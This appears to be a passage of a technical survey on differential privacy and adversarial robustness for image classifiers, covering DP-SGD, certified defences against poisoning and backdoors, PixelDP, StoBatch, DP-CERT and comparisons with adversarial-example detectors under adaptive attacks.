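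- On CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, they trained every layer of two larger networks to recognise smiles, without tuning the settings for robustness. At an ∞-norm of 2/255, accuracy fell to about 1% for a ResNet with 18 layers, with or without privacy.

Bu and Zhang describe the private CelebA networks as almost as robust as the ordinary ones. This holds for ∞-norm attacks, under which both kinds failed. Under 2-norm attacks of size 0.25, the private ResNet with ε = 2 was 47.0% accurate and the ordinary one 66.9%. The gap was 20 points, compared with 12 without an attack.

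They used only gradient-based attacks, namely FGSM, PGD and stronger variants of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the iterative attacks did slightly better than FGSM, as they should when gradients are reliable. The evaluation did not include the Boundary Attack or examples transferred from other models, the two tests that exposed the false robustness on MNIST. Gradient masking could therefore explain part of the advantage.

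### What explains the disagreement

Much of the difference probably comes from how much noise ends up in the weights. In the experiments by Boenisch and colleagues, training took 12,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 250. Each update adds noise with a standard deviation of $0.05\,\sigma C/250$ to every weight. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, so if nothing pulled the weights back, the total after 12,000 updates would be

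$$\sqrt{12{,}000}\times\frac{0.05\,\sigma C}{250}\approx 0.022\,\sigma C .$$

That is 0.03 for σ = 1.3 and $C=1$, but 0.66 for σ = 3 and $C=10$, where it could easily outweigh what the network has learned. Once $C$ is larger than most gradients, raising it further adds noise without keeping more information from the data. Bu and Zhang used thresholds between 0.06 and 0.25 for their robust CIFAR-10 models.

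*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports this explanation with theory. It proves, for a simple kind of network, that DP-SGD tends to increase the loss on adversarial examples. One reason is that the added noise makes the weights grow as training continues, and larger weights amplify changes to the input. The other is that the network learns patterns unrelated to the class, which an attacker can use.

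How much of the network is trained also matters. The strongest results for private models come from training a single linear layer on top of a network already trained on public images, so the noise could not damage the features the classifier relies on. Bu and Zhang themselves point out that their CelebA networks, in which they trained every layer, were much more vulnerable.

The two studies reached opposite conclusions, but in both, more noise went with slightly less robustness when the clipping threshold was small. With $C=1$, raising σ from 0 to 3 made both of Boenisch and colleagues' networks a little easier to attack. In Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 models with robust settings, accuracy at 4/255 rose from 68.9% at ε = 2 to 71.1% at ε = 8, where privacy is weaker and less noise is added. The improvements over ordinary training seem to come from clipping and small steps, and a defender who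 does not need privacy can use both without adding noise.

*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) found that private training helped with random noise in the data. On artificial data at the highest of three noise levels, a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy with private training and 75% without. This is not evidence about robustness to attacks, because no attacker chose the noise.

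### Protection against poisoned training data

Private training gives a guarantee against attackers who tamper with the training set. In a *poisoning* attack, they add, remove or alter training examples to make the model misclassify certain inputs. In a *backdoor* attack, they also plant a trigger, such as a small pattern that appears in some training images with a wrong label. The model learns to return that label whenever the pattern appears in a test image.

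Differential privacy by definition limits how much poisoning can affect a single trained model. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, one poisoned example can raise the probability that training produces a model that mislabels a particular image from 1% to at most $e^2\times1\%\approx7.4\%$. For ten poisoned examples, group privacy allows a factor of $e^{20}$, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it useless.

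*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains useful certificates when many training examples are poisoned. The defender trains many models with DP-SGD, using new random batches and noise each time, and lets them vote on each test image. The certificate works as in randomised smoothing, with the training set in place of the image. Poisoned examples can shift the distribution of trained models only by a limited amount, so a class with a large enough lead still wins the vote.

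Random batches make the guarantee stronger, because a poisoned example takes part in only a few updates. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each of the 50,000 training images had a probability γ = 0.00256 of entering a given batch, and σ was 3. The paper notes that, at such settings, an update behaves much like a Gaussian mechanism with noise level σ/γ. An attacker who adds or removes $R$ examples then faces a training run of $T$ updates with a Gaussian privacy parameter of about

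$$\mu_{\text{train}}=\frac{R\,\gamma\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

Eight passes through the data take about 3,125 updates, which gives $\mu_{\text{train}}\approx0.048\,R$. A class with 99% of the votes stays ahead while $\mu_{\text{train}}$ is below $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$, so this approximation certifies the prediction against about 48 added or removed images. Longer training weakens the certificate because poisoned examples can affect each additional update.

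This guarantee covers only part of a backdoor attack. It ensures that a test image with a trigger gets the same label as it would from models trained on clean data. Those models might also misclassify it, since the trigger is itself a change to the image. The defender therefore adds Gaussian noise to the test image too, and composition combines the two sources of randomness. If the test noise has standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ and the trigger has a 2-norm of $r$, the combined parameter is

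$$\mu=\sqrt{\mu_{\text{train}}^2+(r/\sigma_{\text{test}})^2}.$$

When 99% of the votes agree, the defender can tolerate about 44 changed training images combined with a trigger of size $\sigma_{\text{test}}$, or 24 combined with a trigger twice that size.

For its own certificates, the paper numerically calculates the smallest δ for every ε instead of relying on this approximation. It also treats each combination of added and removed examples separately, which gives tighter results than a single bound for all of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it reports higher certified accuracy against poisoning than an earlier method for DP-SGD by Shijie Liu and colleagues. It also corrects an error in that method, which did not account for how several changed examples can move the sum of the gradients further than a single one can.

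These certificates require a lot of computation, because the defender has to train many models to estimate the vote shares and check $R+1$ combinations of additions and removals to certify against $R$ changes. The noise also lowers accuracy on clean data. A company that deploys a single private model has only the weaker guarantee for a single model, and without noise at prediction time it has no certificate against changes to the test image.

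## Protecting training data and predictions in one model

PixelDP can certify that a small change to a test image will not change a network's prediction, and DP-SGD limits what the network memorises about its training images. A hospital that trains a classifier on its patients' scans may need both guarantees, but neither method provides both.

The hospital can train a network with DP-SGD, then add noise at prediction time and issue certificates without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers any post-processing of the trained network. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Augment then Smooth*, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a noise level of 0.25, the smoothed network had a certified accuracy of only 3.3% at a 2-norm radius of 0.25. Useful certificates require a network that recognises noisy images, and networks learn to do this from noisy or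 adversarial copies of their training images.

### Why extra copies use up privacy

DP-SGD's guarantee relies on each record moving the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping threshold $C$. If the hospital adds one altered copy of every scan and clips each gradient separately, one patient's data can move the sum by $2C$, so the hospital must double the noise to keep the same guarantee. With $J$ altered copies per scan, it must multiply the noise by $J+1$.

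Adversarial copies have the same problem, because an attack computes them from the original record and they still contain information about it. Copies also take time and memory, since DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every example.

Clipping and noise also slow learning, and a limited privacy budget may end training early. Wu and colleagues point out that a network that has not finished learning tends to have large gradients with respect to its input, which make adversarial examples easier to find.

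### The Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism

*Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2019) combines PixelDP and DP-SGD in a method called Secure-SGD. Secure-SGD adds noise after the network's first layer, as PixelDP can, and trains the weights with DP-SGD. The two guarantees have separate budgets, $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ for the training records and $\varepsilon_{\text{pixel}}$ for the pixels of a test image.

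The mechanism replaces the classical formula for Gaussian noise with

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}\big(\sqrt{s}+\sqrt{s+\varepsilon}\big),\qquad s=\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

For ε up to 1, this gives almost the same noise level as before, but it also holds for larger ε. In the earlier test case, with vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, it raises PixelDP's certified radius from 0.555σ to about 0.74σ. The best possible radius is 2.33σ.

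The mechanism can also add more noise to some outputs of the first layer than to others. With $m$ outputs and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, output $i$ gets noise with variance $\sigma^2 m w_i$. The designer calculates the sensitivity after dividing each output by $\sqrt{m w_i}$. If an attack can move one output by 1 and another by 0.5 at the same time, the sensitivity with equal noise is 1.12. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 lower it to 1.06, so $\sigma$ can be 5% smaller. Adding unequal noise is the same as rescaling the outputs, adding equal noise and scaling back, so it would also work with Balle and Wang's exact calculation, which needs less noise.

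Secure-SGD adds more noise to outputs where the loss has larger gradients, averaged over the training images. The weights that set this noise are exact statistics of the private data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ does not cover them. Phan and colleagues state that the weights reveal nothing private because they serve only to certify predictions, but the network also needs them to make predictions, so anyone who receives the model receives them. Calculating the weights from public images would avoid this problem.

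The new noise formula and weights raised PixelDP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 8.6 percentage points at $\varepsilon_{\text{pixel}}=8$. Some of this gain may come from less noise, since for $\delta=0.05$ the formula gives about a sixth as much at ε = 8 as at ε = 1. A certificate at ε = 8 would require the runner-up's average score to be below $e^{-16}$, or about one in nine million, which no practical number of runs can establish. The certificates must therefore come from the smaller values of ε tried in the search for the largest radius.

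With private training, Secure-SGD was more accurate under attack than plain DP-SGD by an average of 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.7 on MNIST. On both datasets, it beat a version with equal noise and Balle and Wang's formula by less than 3 points.

### StoBatch

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) proposed StoBatch, a method that includes adversarial training. It adds Laplace noise to the training images, the output of the first layer, and the part of the loss that uses the true labels, rather than to gradients. It makes adversarial copies from the noisy images and labels them with the network's predictions, so by the post-processing property of differential privacy, the copies should add no privacy loss.

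Every image stays in one fixed batch, and the method draws the noise only once. Phan and colleagues conclude that the privacy budget does not grow with the number of training steps. Their total is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}}=\varepsilon_1+\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\gamma_x}+\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\gamma}+\varepsilon_2,$$

where the terms cover, in order, the loss of the auto-encoder that contains the first layer, the noisy images, the first layer's output and the labels. The constants $\gamma_x$ and $\gamma$ depend on the amount of noise relative to the sensitivity at each place.

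This accounting has a serious problem: it mixes the two meanings of sensitivity. Pixel-level privacy uses the change in output per unit of change in the input, while private training needs the total change from replacing one record with another. The proof uses the per-unit value, 1, for the noise meant to hide a training image. StoBatch scales pixels from −1 to 1, so replacing one MNIST image can change its 784 pixels by a total of 1,568. The term for the noisy images could therefore be too small by a factor of 1,568.

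The algorithm also adds the same noise vector to every training image. Subtracting one noisy image from another cancels the noise and leaves the exact difference between two private images. The shared noise may also explain why StoBatch loses little accuracy under stricter privacy. On MNIST at $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}=0.2$, the scale of the image noise is about ten or more times the full range of a pixel, but a network can learn to compensate for a fixed offset. StoBatch's accuracy under attack fell only from 89.6% at $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}=2$ to 82.7% at 0.2. The accuracy of Secure-SGD, which relies on DP-SGD, fell from 78.6% to 41.6%.

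#### The certified bound

StoBatch derives its certificates from the noise in the image and in the first layer. Suppose the image noise alone achieves $\varepsilon_{\text{pixel}}$ for attacks up to size $\kappa$, and the first-layer noise alone achieves it for attacks up to size $\varphi$. For an attack of size 1, the two values of ε are then $\varepsilon_{\text{pixel}}/\kappa$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{pixel}}/\varphi$. Composition adds them, so the combination achieves $\varepsilon_{\text{pixel}}$ for attacks up to size

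$$\frac{\kappa\varphi}{\kappa+\varphi}.$$

With $\kappa=0.2$ and $\varphi=0.3$, the combined size is 0.12, less than either noise would certify alone. Composition is the right rule for a computation that uses the image twice, and the proof multiplies scores from separate noisy computations. A network that adds both kinds of noise in a single run uses the image only once, so it could certify 0.3, the larger of the two sizes.

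The published radii are also too large for the noise that StoBatch uses at prediction time. To keep accuracy up, StoBatch reuses the fixed training noise and adds fresh noise at a reduced scale, half the original on MNIST and a tenth on CIFAR-10. The formula for the radius still uses the full scale, but the reused noise is a fixed offset and gives no protection against an attacker. The certified radii should therefore be two times smaller on MNIST and ten times smaller on CIFAR-10.

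#### Accuracy under attack

Phan and colleagues tested StoBatch with FGSM and three iterated attacks, including PGD, all limited in the ∞-norm. The table shows the share of attacked MNIST images that each model classified correctly with a claimed certificate at least as large as the attack. This share depends on the attack, so it is not certified accuracy in the usual sense. The attack sizes are halved to match the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale.

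| Model | $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ | r = 0.025 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | no private training | 94.2% | 77.5% under FGSM, 9.1% under iterated attacks |
| Secure-SGD | 1 | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| StoBatch | 1 | 84.3% | 72.4% |

PixelDP did best against attacks of size up to 0.1, and StoBatch did best at 0.15 and above. PixelDP's results at 0.3 also show how much testing with FGSM alone can overstate robustness.

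On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}=2$, StoBatch averaged about 45% accuracy under attacks of 100 to 2,000 steps, compared with 29% for Secure-SGD. Its accuracy hardly changed as the attack size rose from 0.025 to 0.25, which is a sign of gradient masking. All four attacks use gradients, and Phan and colleagues do not describe averaging those gradients over the noise, so these results are weak evidence of robustness.

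### DP-CERT

Wu and colleagues' method, DP-CERT, trains on altered copies without weakening the privacy guarantee. For each training image $x_i$, it makes $J$ noisy copies, averages their gradients with that of the original, and only then clips the result:

$$\bar g_i=\operatorname{clip}_C\!\Big(\frac{1}{J+1}\sum_{j=0}^{J}\nabla_\theta L(x_i^{\,j},y_i)\Big),$$

where $x_i^{\,0}$ is the original image. Everything that the update learns from the record passes through this one clipped gradient, so the record can still move the sum by at most $C$. The rest of DP-SGD stays the same, and so does its privacy guarantee. Soham De and colleagues introduced this averaging in 2022 to make private models more accurate. DP-CERT uses it with the same Gaussian noise that the network will face at prediction time, then certifies predictions by randomised smoothing.

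The argument holds for any kind of copy, including adversarial ones. It also avoids the problem with StoBatch's privacy proof, because clipping limits a whole record's effect, no matter how much its pixels differ from another record's.

Wu and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned an existing network pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 0.25 with $\sigma=0.25$. Both private methods have ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

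| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
| DP-CERT with noisy copies | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |

One noisy copy per image was enough on CIFAR-10 and two were enough on the other data sets, with more copies making little difference. Adversarial copies raised the CIFAR-10 result to 44.3% at this noise level but lowered it at higher ones, so Wu and colleagues recommend plain noise, which takes much less computation.

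On CIFAR-10, they report certified accuracy up to 2.5 times that of TransDenoiser, the best earlier method with both guarantees. They took TransDenoiser's figures from its paper instead of running the method themselves, and the two methods started from different pretrained networks.

Wu and colleagues also measured how strongly the loss reacts to changes in each MNIST test image (the gradient). After DP-SGD, the images fell into two groups, one with very large gradients. Wu and colleagues attribute these large gradients to clipping, which reduces the influence of unusual training images, so the network never learns them well. Training with noisy copies made large gradients less common. Images with larger certified radii tended to have smaller gradients, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

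### Certified predictions as privacy for the user

A certificate can also protect the person who submits an input. Jin and colleagues consider a health service that recommends insulin to a user. An observer who sees the recommendation and knows the user's age, height and other details could try to work out the user's body mass index (BMI). A certificate for distance $R$ leaves the observer with a range of possible BMI values at least $2R$ wide, unless the certificate is wrong, which has a small probability.

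In the experiment described earlier, the median range grew by 27%. Most of the uncertainty existed even without the defence, because a single label reveals little about a numerical attribute.

This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it depends on the input. A record close to the decision boundary has a small $R$ and gets almost no protection. Two nearly identical records on opposite sides of the boundary get different answers, so an observer can tell the records apart. A single noisy run of a network with pixel-level privacy would protect both records, because the distribution of its answers is almost the same for each. Averaging many runs makes the label reliable but removes this protection. The service also has to keep the certified radius secret, because it would reveal how far the record is from the boundary.

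Jin and colleagues also tested smoothing against *model inversion*, in which an attacker reconstructs a typical input for a class, such as a person's face. The attacker makes small changes to an image and checks whether the predicted label changes. Smoothing reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%. At a success rate of 21%, the smoothed model was still 98.4% accurate, while a model trained with DP-SGD was 61.7% accurate with similar protection.

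Despite this result, smoothing is not a substitute for private training. DP-SGD limits the influence of single training records, whereas model inversion recovers what the records of a class have in common. The certificate does not cover the training data, and an attacker can try changes larger than $R$. Jin and colleagues recommend DP-SGD for protecting training records, and they found that smoothing does not stop an attacker from copying the model by training another one on its outputs. Because DP-CERT already smooths its predictions, it could offer this protection for users alongside its other two guarantees.

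### The price of both guarantees

The table shows how much accuracy on unaltered images Wu and colleagues' networks lost. All the private networks have ε = 3.

| Data set | Ordinary | DP-SGD | DP-CERT, σ = 0.25 | DP-CERT, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 89.7% | 87.6% | 88.6% |

At $\sigma=0.25$, private training accounts for most of the loss, and the noisy copies add at most another 2.1 points. These figures leave out part of the loss, because Wu and colleagues measured them without the noise that certificates require at prediction time.

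The DP-CERT experiments do not show how much certified accuracy is lost to privacy, because they did not include a network trained on noisy images without privacy. Cohen and colleagues, using networks trained without privacy, certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, while DP-CERT certified about the same share at a radius of 0.25. This comparison is rough because the networks differ and DP-CERT's had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet.

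The MNIST results for PixelDP and Secure-SGD are more closely comparable, because both experiments used the same network design and added noise after the first layer. At an attack size of 0.025, private training with $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}=1$ lowered the share of predictions that were both correct and certified by 7.5 percentage points.

Accuracy falls much further under stricter privacy. On MNIST, Secure-SGD's accuracy under attack was about 30 points lower at $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}=0.2$ than at 2. On CIFAR-10, it was about 18 points lower at $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}=2$ than at 10.

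## Comparing the defence with adversarial-example detectors

A defender can leave a classifier unchanged and add a *detector*, which flags inputs that look adversarial. Papers often report detectors that catch more than 90% of FGSM or DeepFool examples, while PixelDP certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images against small attacks. These figures measure different things, so they do not show which defence is better.

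### A label, a certificate and an alarm

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that an ordinary network calls it a dog. A detector raises an alarm but gives no label, whereas a classifier that averages over noise may still answer "cat". PixelDP can also certify that no change up to a stated size would alter its answer.

Researchers score these outputs differently:

- Correct labels count towards *accuracy under attack*, which holds only for the attacks in the test.
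- Correct labels with a large enough certificate count towards *certified accuracy*, which holds for every attack up to the stated size.
- The *detection rate* is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unaltered inputs that it flags.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every input catches every attack. False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9 adversarial inputs and about 50 unaltered ones, so roughly five out of six alarms are false.

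Some papers summarise a detector by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that it gives a random adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a random unaltered image. Wu, Arora and colleagues report AUCs of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet. But two detectors with an AUC of 96% can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-alarm rate. If 4% of adversarial examples score below every unaltered image and the rest score above, the detector can catch 96% of attacks with no false alarms. If 4% of unaltered images score above every adversarial example and the rest score below, it catches no attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

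The choice of test images also affects the comparison. *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* describes a test with 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, all made from images that the network had classified correctly. The detection rate therefore excludes the network's mistakes on clean images, which lower certified accuracy.

A detector's alarm is useful if someone can deal with the flagged input, as when a radiologist reads a scan that the software refused. It helps less in a car that has to read a road sign immediately. An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working may be satisfied with an alarm on every input.

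### Acting only on certified predictions

PixelDP works somewhat like a detector if it refuses to answer whenever it cannot issue a large enough certificate. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest this for applications where a person can handle the refused inputs. In their CIFAR-10 test, described earlier, PixelDP answered more than 60% of inputs when it required a certificate of at least 0.05, and 93.9% of those answers were correct. They do not state the attack size for the 93.9% figure. If that figure is for unaltered images, the network gave correct, certified answers for at least $0.60\times0.939\approx56\%$ of them.

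Refusing images that have no certificate protects against larger attacks than the certificates alone cover. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a classifier robust to attacks of one size can serve as a detector for attacks twice as large. Suppose the original image and the altered one both have a certificate of 0.05, and they are at most 0.1 apart. The point halfway between them lies within 0.05 of each, so it must have the same label as both, which means the attack has not changed the label. If the altered image has no certificate, the system refuses it. So if the original's answer is correct and certified, no attack of size up to 0.1 can produce a wrong answer, apart from the small chance of a false certificate.

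The system also rejects many unaltered images, because a certificate measures how far the winning class is ahead and does not test for tampering. An unaltered picture may have no clear winner if it is blurred or ambiguous. For PixelDP's ImageNet network with $r_0=0.3$, requiring a certificate of 0.2 would discard almost a third of the correct answers.

As Tramèr points out, a certified defence can fail to certify an input that is in fact robust. Such refusals result from imprecision in the calculation, and tighter bounds and more noisy runs can reduce them. These improvements cannot certify an image that lies close to a decision boundary.

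### Converting the scores for 1,000 images

Tramèr measures both classifiers and detectors by *robust accuracy with detection*. A system succeeds on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within the attack size. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as a failure, so a system cannot do well by rejecting everything.

Papers on detectors rarely report this measure, but their other figures may give a lower bound:

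$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\;\ge\;1-(\text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{classifier's error rate}).$$

The miss rate is the share of adversarial examples the detector fails to flag. The true value can be higher because the same image may count towards more than one of the three rates.

The table applies the measure to three systems and 1,000 images, with an attack size of 0.1 in the 2-norm. All the figures are invented.

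| System (invented figures) | Unaltered images answered correctly | Unaltered images refused | Successes at attack size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-averaging classifier, answers everything | 870 | 0 | 480 to 780 |
| Same classifier, refuses without a certificate of 0.05 | 580 | 380 | 580 |
| Ordinary classifier with a detector | 900 to 950 | 50 | 800 to 900, for the tested attack |

In the first row, the classifier labels 480 images correctly with a certificate of 0.1, and it still labels 780 correctly under the strongest attack tried so far. The number it would label correctly under the strongest possible attack is between these two figures.

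The second system answers on 620 unaltered images and gets 580 right. By the halfway-point argument, all 580 count as successes at size 0.1. No attack can reduce this number, but the system gives up 290 correct answers to obtain the guarantee.

In the third row, the ordinary classifier mislabels 50 unaltered images. The detector flags 50 unaltered images and misses 100 of the 1,000 adversarial examples. If these failures all involve different images, 200 fail and 800 succeed. If they overlap as much as possible, 900 succeed.

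The detector has the most successes, but that result holds only for the tested attack. If an adaptive attacker evades the detector on 980 images, at most 20 successes remain. The choice therefore depends on whether attackers will adapt and whether the defender can tolerate refusing 380 of every 1,000 unaltered images.

### Detectors' own results on FGSM and DeepFool

No one appears to have published a test of PixelDP and a detector on the same images with the same attacks, and no detector paper appears to name a differential-privacy defence as its state-of-the-art baseline. Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP only with other classifiers. They listed automated detection among the heuristic defences, most of which attackers had already broken.

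Published studies have tested detectors against FGSM and DeepFool. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) uses additional networks to monitor the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (2023) uses differences between versions of an image to detect attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) removes noise from the image and flags the image if the label changes.

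| Detector | Data set | FGSM detected | DeepFool detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer networks | MNIST | 99.5% | 91.4% |
| Observer networks | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 94.2% |
| Image differences | MNIST | almost all | 97.2% |
| Image differences | CIFAR-10 | almost all | at least 96.8% |
| Noise reduction | ImageNet, GoogLeNet | – | 94.5% |
| Noise reduction | ImageNet, CaffeNet | – | 96.9% |

The observer networks had false-alarm rates of 0.12% in the FGSM test and 0.07% in the DeepFool test. The noise-reduction detector raised 725 correct alarms and 53 false ones on GoogLeNet. FGSM and DeepFool are standard attacks on the classifier and are not designed to evade a detector.

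Where the table has figures for both attacks, detectors do better on FGSM than on DeepFool. In Cao and Gong's tests, averaging over noise did better on DeepFool than on FGSM. A likely reason is that FGSM makes a larger change, which is easier to detect but harder for noise to reverse. A comparison would therefore tend to favour the detector if it used only FGSM, and averaging if it used only DeepFool.

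A detector's performance also depends on the attacks used to train it. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), detectors trained on DeepFool examples did not generalise well to other attacks, while detectors trained on an iterative attack generalised relatively well to DeepFool. The attacker in those tests had access to the classifier but not to the detector.

*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* also tested an attacker who knew the defence. This attacker changed the Carlini–Wagner attack so that the network would give the same wrong label before and after noise reduction. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 67% of the time, compared with nearly 100% without the detector. The detection rate against unaware attackers greatly overstates the protection against an attacker who knows the defence.

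*Shapes are not enough*, a 2026 paper on particle physics, comes closer to a direct comparison because it scores a detector and adversarial training on the same measure, the share of attacks that still fool the system. The detector reduced this share to between 5% and 8%, lower than adversarial training did. However, the attacks came from other training runs, so the attacker had not optimised them against the detector under test. The measure also leaves out real events that the detector wrongly rejects, a problem that adversarial training does not have.

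Detectors can also protect models trained with DP-SGD. *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model* reports an AUC of 0.95 against PGD for such a detector on tabular data, although the detector failed against attacks whose altered records resembled real ones. The result doesn't compare a detector with pixel-level privacy, because DP-SGD applies privacy to training rather than to input pixels.

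### What happens when attackers target the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. One did not know the detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew its design but not its trained parameters. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten were much less effective than their inventors had claimed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten.

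One defence retrained the network with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of them when the attacker was unaware of the defence. An attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded every time and needed an average change only 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, the same approach needed a false-alarm rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks, even against an unaware attacker.

The most effective of the ten relied on randomness. It used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, and ran each image through the network about 30 times. If $F_i(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$ and $L$ is the number of runs, the detector calculates

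$$U(x)=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|F_i(x)\|_2^2-\Big\|\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}F_i(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

and raises an alarm if $U(x)$ is above a threshold. $U$ is zero if all runs agree and grows as they disagree. Suppose each run gives a probability of 1 to a single class, and 99% of the runs choose the same one. Then $U=1-(0.99^2+0.01^2)\approx0.0198$, just below the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST. The detector therefore measures much the same lead as a PixelDP certificate. But dropout does not add calibrated noise to the image, so a low $U$ does not guarantee that nearby images have the same label.

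This detector still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then searched for changes that would fool many fixed versions of the network at once, much as OptMargin fools many shifted copies of an image. This succeeded 98% of the time. The average change had to be 1.8 times larger on MNIST and about five times larger on CIFAR-10, where it was still invisible. They considered randomness the most promising direction for further work.

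*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations* (2019) uses a similar method, which detects attacks from how a model responds to random changes in its input. The paper reports that the method withstood the Carlini–Wagner attack with four adaptations. This is better evidence than a test with only standard attacks. But the detector's inventors ran the test themselves, and Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt shows how easily a tester can mistake a weak adaptive attack for a strong defence.

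### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr argues that detecting adversarial examples is not much easier than classifying them correctly, although many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier. The halfway-point argument shows how to turn a robust classifier into a detector for attacks twice as large. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a detector that works for attacks up to size $r$ can be turned into a classifier that works up to $r/2$, with the same robust accuracy.

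If the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier uses the label that comes with it. Otherwise, the classifier searches for an accepted image within $r/2$ of the altered one and uses that image's label. When the detector works on the original, the search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original, which lies within $r/2$ of the altered image. Any image the search finds is at most $r/2+r/2=r$ from the original, so the detector's guarantee covers it and the label is right.

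This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long for a deep network, but Tramèr still considers it a useful check on claims about detectors. Existing evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. A very robust detector would therefore imply an equally surprising classifier.

He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Twelve implied a classifier with better robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained classifier of the time. A CIFAR-10 detector from 2019, for example, implied 75% accuracy at a 2-norm of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Another paper claimed at least 74% accuracy on MNIST for attacks up to 8.9. That is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could swap one for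 the other.

Tramèr's result does not prove that the twelve claims are false, and he leaves open the possibility that extra computing power at prediction time could produce much more robust classifiers. He also treats detection rates for fixed attacks as estimates of worst-case performance. A paper that claims only to detect standard FGSM examples is making a weaker claim, although readers may mistake it for the stronger one. His proofs also require a true measure of distance, which excludes some attacks, such as stickers measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover.

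The results for certified defences fit the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for ∞-norm attacks of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% for attacks of 8/255. When both attack sizes were doubled, to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. So a detector that appears to tolerate attacks twice as large as a classifier does may not be a better defence.

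### Whether a certificate improves security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security, because adversarial examples can have them too. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is currently a reliable basis for action. This supports refusing uncertified inputs, but a refusal does not mean that an attack has been detected, because many unaltered images also lack a certificate. They accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certificates, because such examples often lie near a decision boundary, but point out that no theory guarantees this.

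They also consider the reply that any certificate improves security, even if it leaves other attacks open. They answer that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protection. This is a prediction about users, not a flaw in the proofs, and it also applies to detectors, since an operator may trust every input that raises no alarm. In a comparison, the certificate's attack size and norm therefore have to match what attackers can actually do.

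### Is PixelDP still a fair baseline?

PixelDP is no longer state of the art in certified robustness, because later analyses certify robustness to much larger attacks with the same noise. It is therefore fairer to compare a detector with modern randomised smoothing than with PixelDP's original certificates, which understate the robustness that the noise provides.

An adversarially trained network is the better baseline for accuracy under attack, especially in the ∞-norm. The network that Tramèr used for CIFAR-10 was 79% accurate at an attack size of 4/255 and 44% accurate at 13/255. PixelDP was 69% accurate at about 2.6/255 and had zero accuracy at about 15/255. The two tests used different versions of PGD, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

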